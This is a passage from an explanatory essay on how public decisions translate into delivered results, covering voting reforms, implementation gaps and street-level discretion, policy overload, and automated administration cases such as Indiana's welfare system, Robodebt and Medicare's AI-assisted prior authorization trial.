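The signs reverse in every row, as one would expect if the machines caused the changes. Another factor could have caused them only if it had favoured the same states after 1998 and the others after 2002.

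States spent an average of about 10 percent of their budgets on health care, so a rise of 3.4 percentage points was an increase of roughly a third. They do not appear to have increased their total spending. The money seems to have come from "administration and planning", although the accounts do not show exactly what the states cut.

The effect on birth weight is plausible because prenatal visits can improve a mother's nutrition and lead to treatment for infections that cause premature birth. A general improvement in health is an unlikely explanation, because Fujiwara found only negligible effects on mothers who had completed primary school. These mothers were less likely to have gained an effective vote or to depend on public clinics.

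The estimates are imprecise, however, because there are only 27 states. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in low-weight births runs from about 0.05 to 1 percentage point, and the estimate for prenatal visits in the table could be due to chance. The estimate for prenatal visits became more precise when Fujiwara controlled for other characteristics of the states.

A later study of the same voting machines, *Free or fair elections?* (2020), found that giving more low-income people an effective vote did not necessarily increase public spending. It also found that voter registration grew faster where the machines were in use, which may mean some people were voting more than once. Fujiwara's result for the share of spending on health could hold without a rise in total spending, but the later study is a reason not to expect every extension of the vote to increase budgets.

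### Why the results differ

Statistical precision alone does not explain the different results. Fujiwara's estimated effect on low-weight births is about half a standard deviation, and Dynes and Holbein could have detected an effect of that size for almost any of their measures.

One likely reason is the size of the political change. Women's suffrage brought about a 40 percent increase in voting among adults, according to Kose and colleagues, and the machines gave an effective vote to about a tenth of Brazilian voters. By contrast, a few hundred votes can decide which party controls a state, even if what its people want hasn't changed much.

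New voters may also differ from existing voters more than Democrats and Republicans differ from each other in a closely divided state, where the two parties compete for many of the same people. In a 2013 survey in Brazil, 51 percent of the poorest group named health care as a priority for the government, compared with 40 percent of the richest.

How directly a service acts on a condition matters too. Boiling milk kills the germs that make a child ill, while a state tax cut is only one of many things that affect unemployment. Dynes and Holbein's main measures of health and family life were health spending, immigration, abortion, divorce and births. These did not include child mortality or birth weight, so their results do not contradict Miller's or Fujiwara's.

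The political scientist Jacob Grumbach told the Niskanen Center he had found that recent changes in party control affected the share of people with health insurance. States can change this share fairly directly because they help decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. But insurance coverage is closer to a measure of what government delivers than a measure of people's health.

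Grumbach also argues against expecting large party effects in earlier decades, when the parties were less distinct. The segregationist George Wallace, for example, was Alabama's Democratic governor into the 1980s. But Dynes and Holbein tested whether the effects of party control changed over time and still found no effects.

Time lags probably explain less of the difference than one might think. Four years may be too short for a school reform to raise graduation rates, but Miller found that spending rose within a year of suffrage. The effects Fujiwara found usually began the year after an election, although the whole country took two elections to switch to voting machines.

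Who holds office may matter more outside the United States. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020) studied 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015 in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*. Deaths among children under five fell more where voters elected a female mayor. *Linking political exposures to child and maternal health outcomes*, a review of research from several countries, links left-of-centre governments to better child health through stronger welfare states. These are associations, and places that elect women or left-wing parties may differ in other ways that help children. In the American states, similar associations mostly disappeared when researchers used stricter methods.

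The choice of what to study could also explain part of the difference. Dynes and Holbein examined many measures because, they warn, researchers and journals tend to publish positive findings and leave null results unpublished. Miller and Fujiwara each focused on a service that the new voters were likely to want. Fujiwara's result for health spending would still be very unlikely to arise by chance after allowing for all eight categories of spending. Even so, evidence that votes can change child health does not show that they can change economic growth or crime to the same extent.

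### How elites can offset a gain in votes

Giving more people the vote may also fail to change conditions because those who stand to lose find other ways to get what they want. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled this in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). In their model, a small elite wants to hold wages down, and citizens want a competitive labour market. Democracy gives citizens more formal power, but the elite can spend money on informal power, such as lobbying, bribery or armed force. Whichever side has more power overall decides how the labour market works and whether the country is a democracy in the next period.

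In simplified form, the elite wins if

φX ≥ ω + η

Here X is what the elite spends, and φ is how much power each dollar buys. The citizens' informal power, ω, varies unpredictably with how well they organise. The extra power they get from democracy is η, which is zero in a dictatorship.

Suppose each $1 million buys one unit of power, and the elite in a dictatorship spends $10 million. It wins whenever ω is 10 or less. If democracy then gives citizens 4 extra units and the elite raises its spending to $14 million, the elite wins in the same cases as before. Citizens have the vote, but their chance of getting higher wages has not changed.

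The elite offsets the whole gain because it keeps spending until another dollar would raise its chance of winning too little to be worth it. Winning is worth as much to the elite in a democracy as in a dictatorship, so it stops spending at the same chance of winning in both.

This result depends on strong assumptions. If democracy makes bribery or violence less effective, φ falls and the elite may offset only part of the citizens' gain. If the vote gives citizens a large enough advantage, the elite may give up altogether. The elite may also have little reason to spend anything if the stakes are low. Low stakes could help explain why suffrage and voting machines changed health policy, since hygiene campaigns did not threaten employers' control over wages, and Brazil's states moved money within their budgets without clearly spending more.

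The model does not specify at what stage of policymaking a real elite would use its informal power. Employers might lobby legislators to block a minimum wage, or they might let the law pass and bribe the inspectors, and a study of decisions would miss the bribery.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Black men gained the vote, but white landowners kept a supply of cheap labour through violence and intimidation, and Southern states later took the vote away from most Black citizens. This exclusion still mattered after the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote. Carruthers and Wanamaker, in *Municipal Housekeeping*, attribute up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the amendment. But most Black southerners still could not vote, and schools for white children gained far more than schools for Black children.

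## From law to result when people administer it

A decision can have no effect even if no powerful group tries to defeat it. Officials still have to carry it out, which often requires several agencies to agree and many employees to use their judgement. The best-known study of implementation, as this step is called, is about a jobs programme in Oakland, California, that hardly anyone opposed.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

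Miernyk (1977) reports in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* that unemployment among men in Oakland was 8 percent in 1960 and 7.8 percent in 1970, and that the problem was especially severe among young Black men. In the 1960s the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a new federal agency, agreed to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal in the city. A private company was to lease space, expand and hire minority workers.

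The standard account is Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984), first published in 1973. The money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, yet several years later there were almost no results, as O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*.

Pressman and Wildavsky thought the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Officials needed approvals from many participants and had to maintain agreements after reaching them. The EDA wanted projects that were financially sound, would stimulate growth and would employ jobless Black residents. Few of those residents had the necessary skills, so the Department of Labor had to help with training. The EDA set up a task force to speed up the work, but its staff in Washington apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency.

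A study of decisions (D) would have counted the funding as a success for anyone who wanted the federal government to help Oakland's unemployed. People soon disagreed about whether the programme succeeded at later stages. After the New York Times reviewed the book favourably, Oakland's mayor wrote to the paper that a terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minorities.

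Miernyk found it hard to say who was right. The regular unemployment figures covered five counties, so they could not show what had happened in one part of that area. Jobs in Oakland were also not the same as jobs for its residents, since about half of employed residents worked outside the city by 1970.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The projects suffered long delays, but by the end of 1972 spending on 53 of them had exceeded $26 million. A researcher who measured delivery (S) after three years could have found far less than one who measured it after seven.

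### Why small risks add up

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points at which the programme needed a decision. Many of these required more than one participant to agree, which made 70 clearances in all. If each clearance has the same probability p, and none depends on any other, then

chance of obtaining all 70 = p⁷⁰

The programme has about a 49 percent chance of obtaining all the clearances if the chance of each is 99 percent, but about a 3 percent chance if the chance of each is 95 percent.

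On these assumptions, voters could control a decision completely and have almost no influence over delivery. Suppose a legislature funds a project in exactly those cities where voters want one. If each project needs 70 clearances, each with a 95 percent chance of being granted, about three in 100 projects will be completed. By Dahl's formula, the voters' power over funding is 1, but their power over completion is only about 0.03.

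Many public programmes work, although by this arithmetic hardly any would. Elinor Bowen offered an explanation in 1982 by dropping the assumption that clearances are independent, as Alexander (1989) notes in *Improbable Implementation*. Officials can ask again after a refusal, combine several clearances into one package, or win over a few participants early so that others follow. The last three rows of the table use invented numbers to show how much each tactic could help.

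| Assumption | Chance of obtaining every clearance |
|---|---|
| 70 clearances at 99% each | 49% |
| 70 clearances at 95% each | 3% |
| 70 clearances at 95% each, with a second try after a refusal | 84% |
| 10 packages of clearances at 95% each | 60% |
| First 10 clearances at 95% each, the other 60 at 99.9% | 56% |

But persistence takes time. If each of 70 clearances has a 95 percent chance of approval, officials should expect three or four refusals, and each new attempt delays the programme. Bowen also suggested reducing the policy itself. A smaller programme needs fewer agreements, but agencies then deliver less than the legislature decided, so the programme can survive while the implementation gap grows.

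Alexander was more critical of the original model. He concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and calculations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that a programme may need organisations to depend on one another to succeed, so removing the links between them would not always help.

The evidence that clearances matter is stronger than the evidence for any particular probability. California's coastal commissions, which date from the 1970s, were better at protecting scenic views than at giving the public access to beaches. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, attributes much of the difference to the number of agencies involved. The commissions had all the legal authority they needed to protect views, but they needed the cooperation of at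 least half a dozen other agencies to provide access. The same commissions did both jobs, which rules out some other explanations, such as a generally incompetent staff, but access may also have been more expensive to provide.

### The officials whom people meet

Even when every agency agrees, the employees who deal with the public make their own choices. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public workers who interact directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. He argued that the individual decisions of these "street-level bureaucrats" add up to their agency's policy.

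Police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Prison guards report inmates for "silent insolence", which may amount to no more than a dirty look. The law still matters, because politicians and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility rules. But someone has to decide whether a particular person meets those rules and how much help to give them.

Street-level bureaucrats can weaken a law without being hostile to it. Lipsky observed that many take the job because they want to be useful, but then have too many clients and too little time to treat each one individually. They sort people into types and develop routines for each. He thought the way welfare offices work probably reduces the number of people who seek help, even though staff do not usually tell anyone not to apply. Such routines can "reroute the intended direction of policy", according to the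 publisher's description of a later edition of his book.

Suppose a majority wins a larger child benefit, but the legislature pays for no extra caseworkers. More parents apply, and the caseworkers cope by closing any file with a missing document instead of telephoning the parent. Some eligible families then don't receive the benefit. The caseworkers have partly blocked the majority's decision, although none of them meant to. A caseworker who disapproves of unmarried parents could do the same on purpose by requiring more proof from them than from other applicants.

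The same discretion can help a law do what the public wanted. Suppose the benefit goes to the parent a child lives with, but both parents are in hospital and the child is staying with an aunt. If the law allows any room for judgement, a caseworker who pays the aunt serves its purpose better than one who pays nobody because no parent is at home.

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues that no set of rules could remove the need for such judgement. In *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017), he holds that officials in a democracy should be efficient, fair, responsive to people's needs and respectful towards them. These demands often conflict. For example, an official who spends an hour on one complicated case has less time for everyone else in the queue. Legislators can settle some of these conflicts in advance, but if they try to settle them all, they will prejudge cases they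 have not seen.

Zacka spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first morning he had to turn away people who came for help with heating costs without an appointment, because the caseworkers were fully booked. That afternoon a caseworker whose client had not shown up told him to send her someone if he thought they needed to be seen. This gave him some power over who would get help. A statute could hardly have specified who should get that free appointment.

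Zacka accepts that officials' discretion can lead to bias, corruption and arbitrary treatment, and that it is especially troubling when the officials are unelected. He also argues that the pressure of the work pushes officials towards indifference, strict enforcement of the rules or excessive concern for particular clients. Officials who adopt one of these attitudes find the job easier to bear because they neglect some of what it requires.

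Even when a caseworker uses good judgement, the public may not have influenced her. She might pay the aunt because she thinks it is right, whatever the public thinks. Public preferences may still matter sometimes because, according to Lipsky, community norms help shape caseworkers' choices. This is the side route in the earlier model, but neither Lipsky nor Zacka measured how strong that influence is.

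### Control from above or adaptation from below

Implementation researchers have long disagreed about how to study what officials do with a decision. Top-down researchers start with the decision, usually a statute, and ask how closely officials and the people it targets followed it. They tend to see discretion as something that can divert a policy from its goals. Bottom-up researchers start with a local problem and examine who works on it and what each of them is trying to achieve. In their view, the statute is only one of several influences on what happens, and local changes to a policy may be sensible responses to local needs.

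In the earlier model's terms, a top-down study is well suited to measuring how strongly delivery follows the law (b). A bottom-up study is more likely to detect the direct effect of local preferences on delivery (e). Neither approach starts with what the public wants, so a researcher studying influence would have to add data on preferences to either one.

Sabatier belonged to the top-down school. He and Daniel Mazmanian proposed six conditions for carrying out a law effectively:

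- clear and consistent objectives
- a sound theory of how the policy will produce the change it aims for
- a legal structure that encourages compliance, for example by limiting the number of agencies that can block the policy
- committed and skilful officials
- continuing support from interest groups, legislators and the executive
- no social or economic change that seriously undermines the policy's support or its theory.

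Legislators can address the first three when they write the law, while the others depend mainly on what happens afterwards.

Sabatier reviewed 24 applications of this framework in ten policy areas. Support from the agency in charge was probably the factor that mattered most consistently. He concluded that the emphasis on clear objectives had been a mistake, because very few programmes have them. Most have several aims that partly conflict, so officials have to balance them even if they want to follow the law faithfully.

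The two most successful cases, the coastal commissions and Britain's Open University, were also the best designed. This supports the top-down view that legislators can do much to control delivery. But Sabatier was assessing his own framework, as he acknowledged, and the cases were not a random sample. He and Mazmanian chose only seven of the 24 cases themselves, though, which reduces the risk that they picked cases to suit their theory.

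The two schools disagree less than their names suggest. Sabatier and Mazmanian agreed that tight control over street-level bureaucrats was impossible, and hoped only to keep their behaviour within acceptable bounds. The remaining dispute is over how wide those bounds should be. Kolodny's argument for equal influence supports narrow bounds, because a caseworker who rewrites the law has more say than other citizens, while Zacka's supports leaving enough room for cases that nobody foresaw. *Top-down and bottom-up implementation* (Buzogany and Pülzl, 2024) reviews later attempts to combine the two approaches.

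How long researchers follow a policy also affects whether they judge it a success. Early studies judged an American programme of extra teaching for disadvantaged children a failure. Its supporters used the criticism to strengthen the law and build political support, and the programme looked better after a decade. Sabatier therefore recommended following policies for 10 to 20 years instead of the usual four to six. Over that period, poor delivery can lead to new decisions.

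### The responsiveness trap

An agency has to carry out many laws at once, so a new one can affect how well it carries out the others. In *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, Adam, Hurka and colleagues argue that democratic governments answer public demands by adding policies and seldom remove old ones. Politicians risk losing office if they ignore these demands, but they gradually overload the agencies if they keep responding without adding staff and money to carry out the new policies. Adam and colleagues call this a responsiveness trap.

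The trap has three parts. As policies become more numerous and complex, public debate deals less with their content. Work piles up in the agencies, which fall behind or apply some laws and neglect others. It also becomes harder to tell which policies work, because each one's effect depends on many others.

Political scientists in the 1970s feared a different kind of overload, in which governments would face so many demands that they could no longer make decisions. Adam and colleagues point out that governments have kept making decisions at a remarkable rate. The strain falls on the people who have to carry them out. A researcher who measured only decisions could therefore find a government highly responsive while its agencies fell further behind.

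Politicians have a stronger incentive to pass a law than to hire the people who will apply it. Voters can see who introduced a new benefit but find it harder to tell who made an office run better. Knill, Steinbacher and Steinebach (2020) argue in *Balancing Trade-Offs between Policy Responsiveness and Effectiveness* that ministries have a similar incentive. A ministry can gain power and status by proposing new policies, and once the government adopts them, much of the work of carrying them out passes to someone else.

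Adam and colleagues credit the accumulated rules with cleaner rivers, better public health and stronger social protection, and they do not conclude that governments should repeal large numbers of laws. Knill and colleagues doubt that citizens will demand less or that governments will find enough money to keep expanding their agencies. They recommend slower growth in policies and closer ties between the people who write them and those who carry them out.

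### Measuring burden against capacity

In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (2023), Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues tested whether such ties help by comparing environmental and social policy in 21 rich democracies from 1976 to 2018. The environmental policies covered air and climate, water and nature, and the social policies covered pensions, unemployment and children.

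They measured the burden on agencies by counting combinations of targets and instruments. If the only targets were carbon dioxide from cars and from factories, and the only instruments were a tax and a legal limit, there would be four possible combinations. A government that taxed both sources but limited neither would score 0.5. The list for environmental policy had 50 targets and 12 main types of instrument. Portugal used 2 percent of the possible combinations in 1976 and 33 percent in 2018.

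To measure administrative capacity, they combined several measures of the quality of public administration with one measure specific to each area, such as spending on the administration of employment services. They then compared burden with capacity on a scale where zero is roughly the average balance between the two and higher scores mean a larger gap. Italy had the largest average gap in both areas, at 1.97 for environmental policy and 2.30 for social policy. Norway had the smallest average gap for environmental policy, at −1.65, and Denmark had the smallest for social policy, at −1.86.

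Finally, they scored each country from 0 to 6 on how closely it connected policymaking with implementation. Half of the score reflected whether policymakers were accountable for implementation, paid for it and organised it. The other half reflected whether the implementing agencies could agree on a common position, whether policymakers consulted them, and whether anyone evaluated the policies.

The gap was smaller where the connection was closer. In social policy, the predicted gap fell from 1.6 at the lowest connection score to 0.1 at the highest. In environmental policy, it fell from 0.1 to −0.4. Countries with closer connections had fewer social policies and more capacity to carry them out. In environmental policy they mainly had more capacity, perhaps because international commitments left them less free to adopt fewer policies.

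Governments with more debt had larger gaps in both areas. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues infer that governments short of money spend less on administration but keep adopting policies. The gap was smaller where electoral competition was stronger, but only in social policy. The researchers suggest that people notice when a benefit fails to arrive, so politicians have to make sure it does. If so, elections may give voters more influence over the delivery of pensions than over pollution inspections, which few people see.

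The team also interviewed 36 officials in Denmark and Italy. The Danish officials generally said they had the resources they needed, while the Italians described overburdened offices and a "big disconnect between the political and the technical" sides of government. These accounts fit the scores, but interviews in two extreme cases only weakly test the scores of the 19 countries in between.

### When more law stops producing more delivery

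Voters can still have influence when there is an implementation gap. If an agency always carried out 80 percent of the inspections that the law required, inspections would still rise and fall with the law. Voters lose influence over delivery when the agency reaches a limit, because requiring more inspections then no longer produces more.

Suppose an environmental agency can inspect 1,000 factories a year. As public concern grows, the legislature raises the number the agency must inspect from 600 to 900, and then to 1,500. The agency carries out 600 inspections, then 900, then 1,000. The legislature responded to voters both times, but the second increase required 600 more inspections and produced only 100. If concern grows again, the legislature can raise the requirement further while the number of inspections stays at 1,000.

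Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues found signs of such a limit. Environmental policies became less effective as the gap widened, and additional measures were largely ineffective once it reached a score of about 1. Italy's average gap in environmental policy was almost twice that. If this estimate is right, Italian voters who persuaded their government to adopt another environmental measure would often have gained very little from it.

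The study did not measure what the public wanted, so the idea that the new policies answered public demands is part of the argument, not a finding. It treated every combination of target and instrument as the same amount of work, and it missed changes that made existing policies more complicated. The results barely changed when the researchers assumed that officials find familiar kinds of policy easier to apply. The link between closer connections and smaller gaps also remained when they controlled for wealth, debt and political institutions, but well-run governments may differ in ways that none of these measures captured.

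Wlezien, Caughey and Warshaw examined the step that this study left out and found that policy decisions often follow public opinion. Together with the evidence on capacity, this means that laws can stay responsive to the public while delivery falls behind, even when human officials administer them without AI. How often this happens is less certain, because these studies did not follow the same policies from opinion to delivery.

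The 2023 study was part of a larger project on policy accumulation, led by Christoph Knill. Goltings (2026) reports in *When policies pile up*, an article for the European Research Council, that the project found policies piling up in all 25 countries it covered. Scandinavian countries usually matched new policies with the means to carry them out, while Italy and France tended not to. Knill now studies how crises affect policymaking. His team found that governments paid less attention to climate change while they were dealing with Covid-19, so a crisis in one area can weaken policy in another.

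An overloaded agency also has to choose which laws to apply. In 2022 local authorities in the German state of Baden-Württemberg said in a public letter that their "load limit has been exceeded" and that they could no longer implement new standards, legal rights and benefits. If such an authority prioritizes a new child benefit that voters want now, it may have to take staff away from housing inspections that voters demanded ten years earlier. A researcher who studied only the benefit would conclude that the authority had responded to the public, and would miss the inspections it no longer carried out.

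## From law to result when software administers it

An agency with more cases than its staff can handle may turn to software, which can speed up the work but also changes who interprets the law. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that when computers decide individual cases, discretion moves from Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats to the people who design the system. Designers have to decide what a vague term in a statute means and how one agency's database should feed another's, and their decisions then apply to everyone.

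Student grants in the Netherlands went through this change. Originally, officials decided largely as they saw fit who needed a grant and how large it should be. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department sometimes refused students he had seen arriving by car. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms and the computer made the decision. An official looked at a case only if the student objected.

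The designers still had choices to make, such as how to translate the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. An administrative court rejected their interpretation of those rules. A caseworker who misreads a rule affects only her own clients, but a misreading built into the software affects every student the rule applies to.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing and policing will change the same way. Automation is easiest where the law has an "if/then" form, and harder where officials have to weigh competing interests.

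In the earlier model's terms, automation tends to close the side route (e), and it can make delivery follow the law more or less closely (b). A mistake in the software counts as decoupling only if a change in the law would no longer have changed what people received.

### Speeding fines and benefits without claims

Dutch speeding fines are an example of software bringing enforcement closer to the law. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver did not pay, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case. Drivers who also ignored a court's fine usually faced no further action. Under the new system, cameras photograph number plates and a computer sends out the fines. Most drivers pay at once or after automatic reminders, and an official sees a case only if the driver appeals.

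This probably gave voters more influence over delivery. If parliament doubled the fine, the increase would now affect nearly everyone the cameras caught, whereas before it would have affected only drivers whom an officer stopped, chose to ticket and made pay.

Bovens and Zouridis also cite a 2000 study of similar agencies by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where software gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily. A system that leaves some judgement to a person may therefore be less accurate than one that leaves none.

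Bovens and Zouridis describe the changes in grants and fines but do not measure how closely delivery followed the law before and after. Other evidence is also thin. In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 and noted how little research had examined whether such systems change policy outcomes.

The law on speeding changed along with the technology. Parliament moved traffic offences from criminal law, which required a judgement on each case, to administrative law, which sets a fixed fine. Prosecutors could once reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law does not allow this. Any unfairness in the result therefore comes from the decision (D), since the software applies it faithfully.

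Software can also deliver a benefit to people who would never have claimed it. Austria (since 2015) and Estonia (since 2019) have used official registers to start family benefits for many new parents without a conventional application. The gain depends on how many eligible families previously failed to claim. It is likely to be small for a well-known benefit that nearly all parents receive, and larger for one limited to poor families. But to deliver a benefit limited to poor families, the agency must also know their incomes, which a register of births does not contain.

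### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, set out to modernise a welfare system that he thought was full of errors and fraud. The state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which set up a website and call centres to replace meetings with local caseworkers. The contract covered food benefits (SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid. The state kept control of policy and made the final decision on who qualified.

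Indiana introduced IBM's system in 59 of its 92 counties, in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, and then halted the expansion. The two groups of counties now administered the same law differently. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared them using records of nearly 3 million recipients. They left out the state's two most populous counties, which never received the system and differed greatly from the rest. Among the remaining counties, food benefit enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before the change.

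The table shows how the automated counties changed relative to the others.

| Programme | How often recipients must requalify | Enrolment after one year | Share of recipients leaving each month | Enrolment six years after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | Every 6 months | −24% | +1.05 points | No difference |
| Food benefits | Every 6 to 12 months | −15% | +0.74 points | −3% |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | −4% | +0.04 points | −2% |

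The losses were largest in the programmes where recipients had to prove their eligibility most often. Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three to check whether this was because the programmes served different people. The pattern was much the same, so the difference probably came from the paperwork.

Under the old system, a caseworker guided the same families through the whole process. Under the new one, staff picked tasks from a computerised queue and callers reached a different operator each time. A single missing document could end a claim, and the notice did not identify which one. About 11,000 documents were awaiting processing in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. Call centre workers sometimes recommended refusing a claim just to make their work look punctual. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman lost her benefits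 after missing an interview while she was in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had called to explain.

Some of the people who lost benefits may have been ineligible, and removing them would have been a success for the governor's campaign against fraud. But those who left the food programme in automated counties had 7.9 percent lower incomes and 5.1 percent higher disability rates than one would expect from the other counties. This suggests that the system removed many people the programme was meant to help. New recipients were also poorer, perhaps because the extra effort discouraged better-off applicants.

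A researcher who looked only at total enrolment could have missed much of the new system's effect. The share of people receiving food benefits fell by 10 percent within six months in the first counties to switch, but by 3 percent or less in the later ones. The Great Recession had begun to push up applications everywhere, which hid the effect.

The problems became obvious as unanswered calls and unprocessed documents piled up. The state stopped the expansion in January 2009, 15 months after the first counties switched. It ended the contract that December and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Estimates of lasting losses are less certain than those for the first few years. The lasting effects on Medicaid were no longer statistically significant when Wu and Meyer allowed for the possibility that the same events had affected counties in the same region.

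Indiana is a fairly clear case of partial decoupling. If the legislature had raised food benefits by $20 a month per person, the automated counties would have paid out about 15 percent less of the extra money after a year than under the old system. Voters would have lost some of their influence over delivery but kept most of it. But the loss came from a package of changes that also included a private contractor and poorly trained operators, so the study cannot show how much of it was due to the software.

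### Robodebt and the yearly average

Australia calculates many social security payments from a person's earnings each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt instead averaged people's annual income across fortnights and demanded repayment from those who appeared to have been overpaid. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (Mortgage Business, 2023).

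An invented example shows how averaging income can create a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, when she claims nothing, then loses her job and correctly receives A$600 a fortnight for the other half. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, which would have entitled her to only A$200, so the software calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit. It bills her for A$5,200 that she does not owe.

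Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many recipients' earnings are not steady. Students are especially likely to get a false result, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The legal magazine LSJ noted that officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the average alone could establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. According to extracts from the commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia, a mismatch in the records did not necessarily mean an overpayment. The department had already reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each year, which had probably uncovered most of the real overpayments.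 Yet in its internal legal advice, the department seems to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income, and so could also be charged a penalty.

People who received the bills discovered the errors almost at once, but stopping the scheme took years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that it continued despite repeated tribunal rulings against averaging and inquiries by several oversight bodies. Each ruling settled one person's debt, while the software kept applying the same formula to everyone else. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced all the averaged debts to zero and apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA.

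The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income. It also examined why lawyers, the tribunal and the ombudsman had not prevented this. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

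Whether this was decoupling depends partly on which decision one compares with delivery (S). Robodebt was an elected government's policy, so the software carried out the ministers' decision but broke a statute that parliament had passed. Truman's refusal to spend the Air Force's money created a similar conflict between two formal decisions.

If the statute is the decision, the result no longer depended on one important part of it. The software would have produced the same averaged debts whether parliament had told the department to count income by the fortnight or by the year. Other parts of the law still mattered. For example, the debts would have been smaller if parliament had let people earn more before losing benefit.

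Michigan had a similar problem with software that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. It treated conflicts between a claimant's information and other records as fraud, even when they came from innocent mistakes. A state review later concluded that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, according to PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

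In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefits. Much of the harm came from the law and how officials and judges interpreted it, although people often describe this as a scandal about an algorithm.

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, even if only a small amount was missing. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Many politicians had called for a tougher approach after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013. A caseworker who reclaimed €10,000 because a parent was €200 short was applying the law as the court then understood it. The problem was a bad law, or a bad reading of it, rather than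 officials failing to carry out what had been decided.

The risk-scoring software, by contrast, affected who received what the law promised. It scored applications on how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked those with high scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Two parents with the same income and childcare costs could therefore face different chances of an investigation, although the benefit rules gave no reason to treat them differently.

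It is hard to tell how much of the harm the scores caused. They selected cases for officials to examine, but the officials decided whether to stop a payment. Many of the parents came under suspicion instead through investigations of the childcare agencies they used. The affair is therefore weaker evidence of decoupling by software than its reputation suggests. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authorities' conduct in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

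### Medicare's AI reviewers

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, has traditionally let doctors carry out most treatments without prior approval. On 1 January 2026 it began testing a stricter system in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For more than a dozen services, including steroid injections in the spine, doctors must now either request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private contractors do the reviews with the help of AI.

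The trial is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model and is due to last six years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the trial, hopes it will reduce fraud and unnecessary treatment. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the trial does not change the existing rules on coverage, payment or appeals. A study of the law would therefore find no change in the treatments patients are entitled to, even if the treatments they received changed.

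The contractors earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. In simplified form, the payment for refusing a request for advance approval is

payment = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q

Here B is what Medicare usually spends when a patient in the area has the treatment. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier, q, is 1, 0.95 or 0.9, depending on the contractor's performance.

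Suppose B is $2,000, d is 10 percent and q is 1. The contractor earns $450 if it refuses the request and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves the request. With the lowest quality score, it would earn $405 for the same refusal. A contractor could therefore make up for the largest quality penalty by issuing about 11 percent more refusals that stand.

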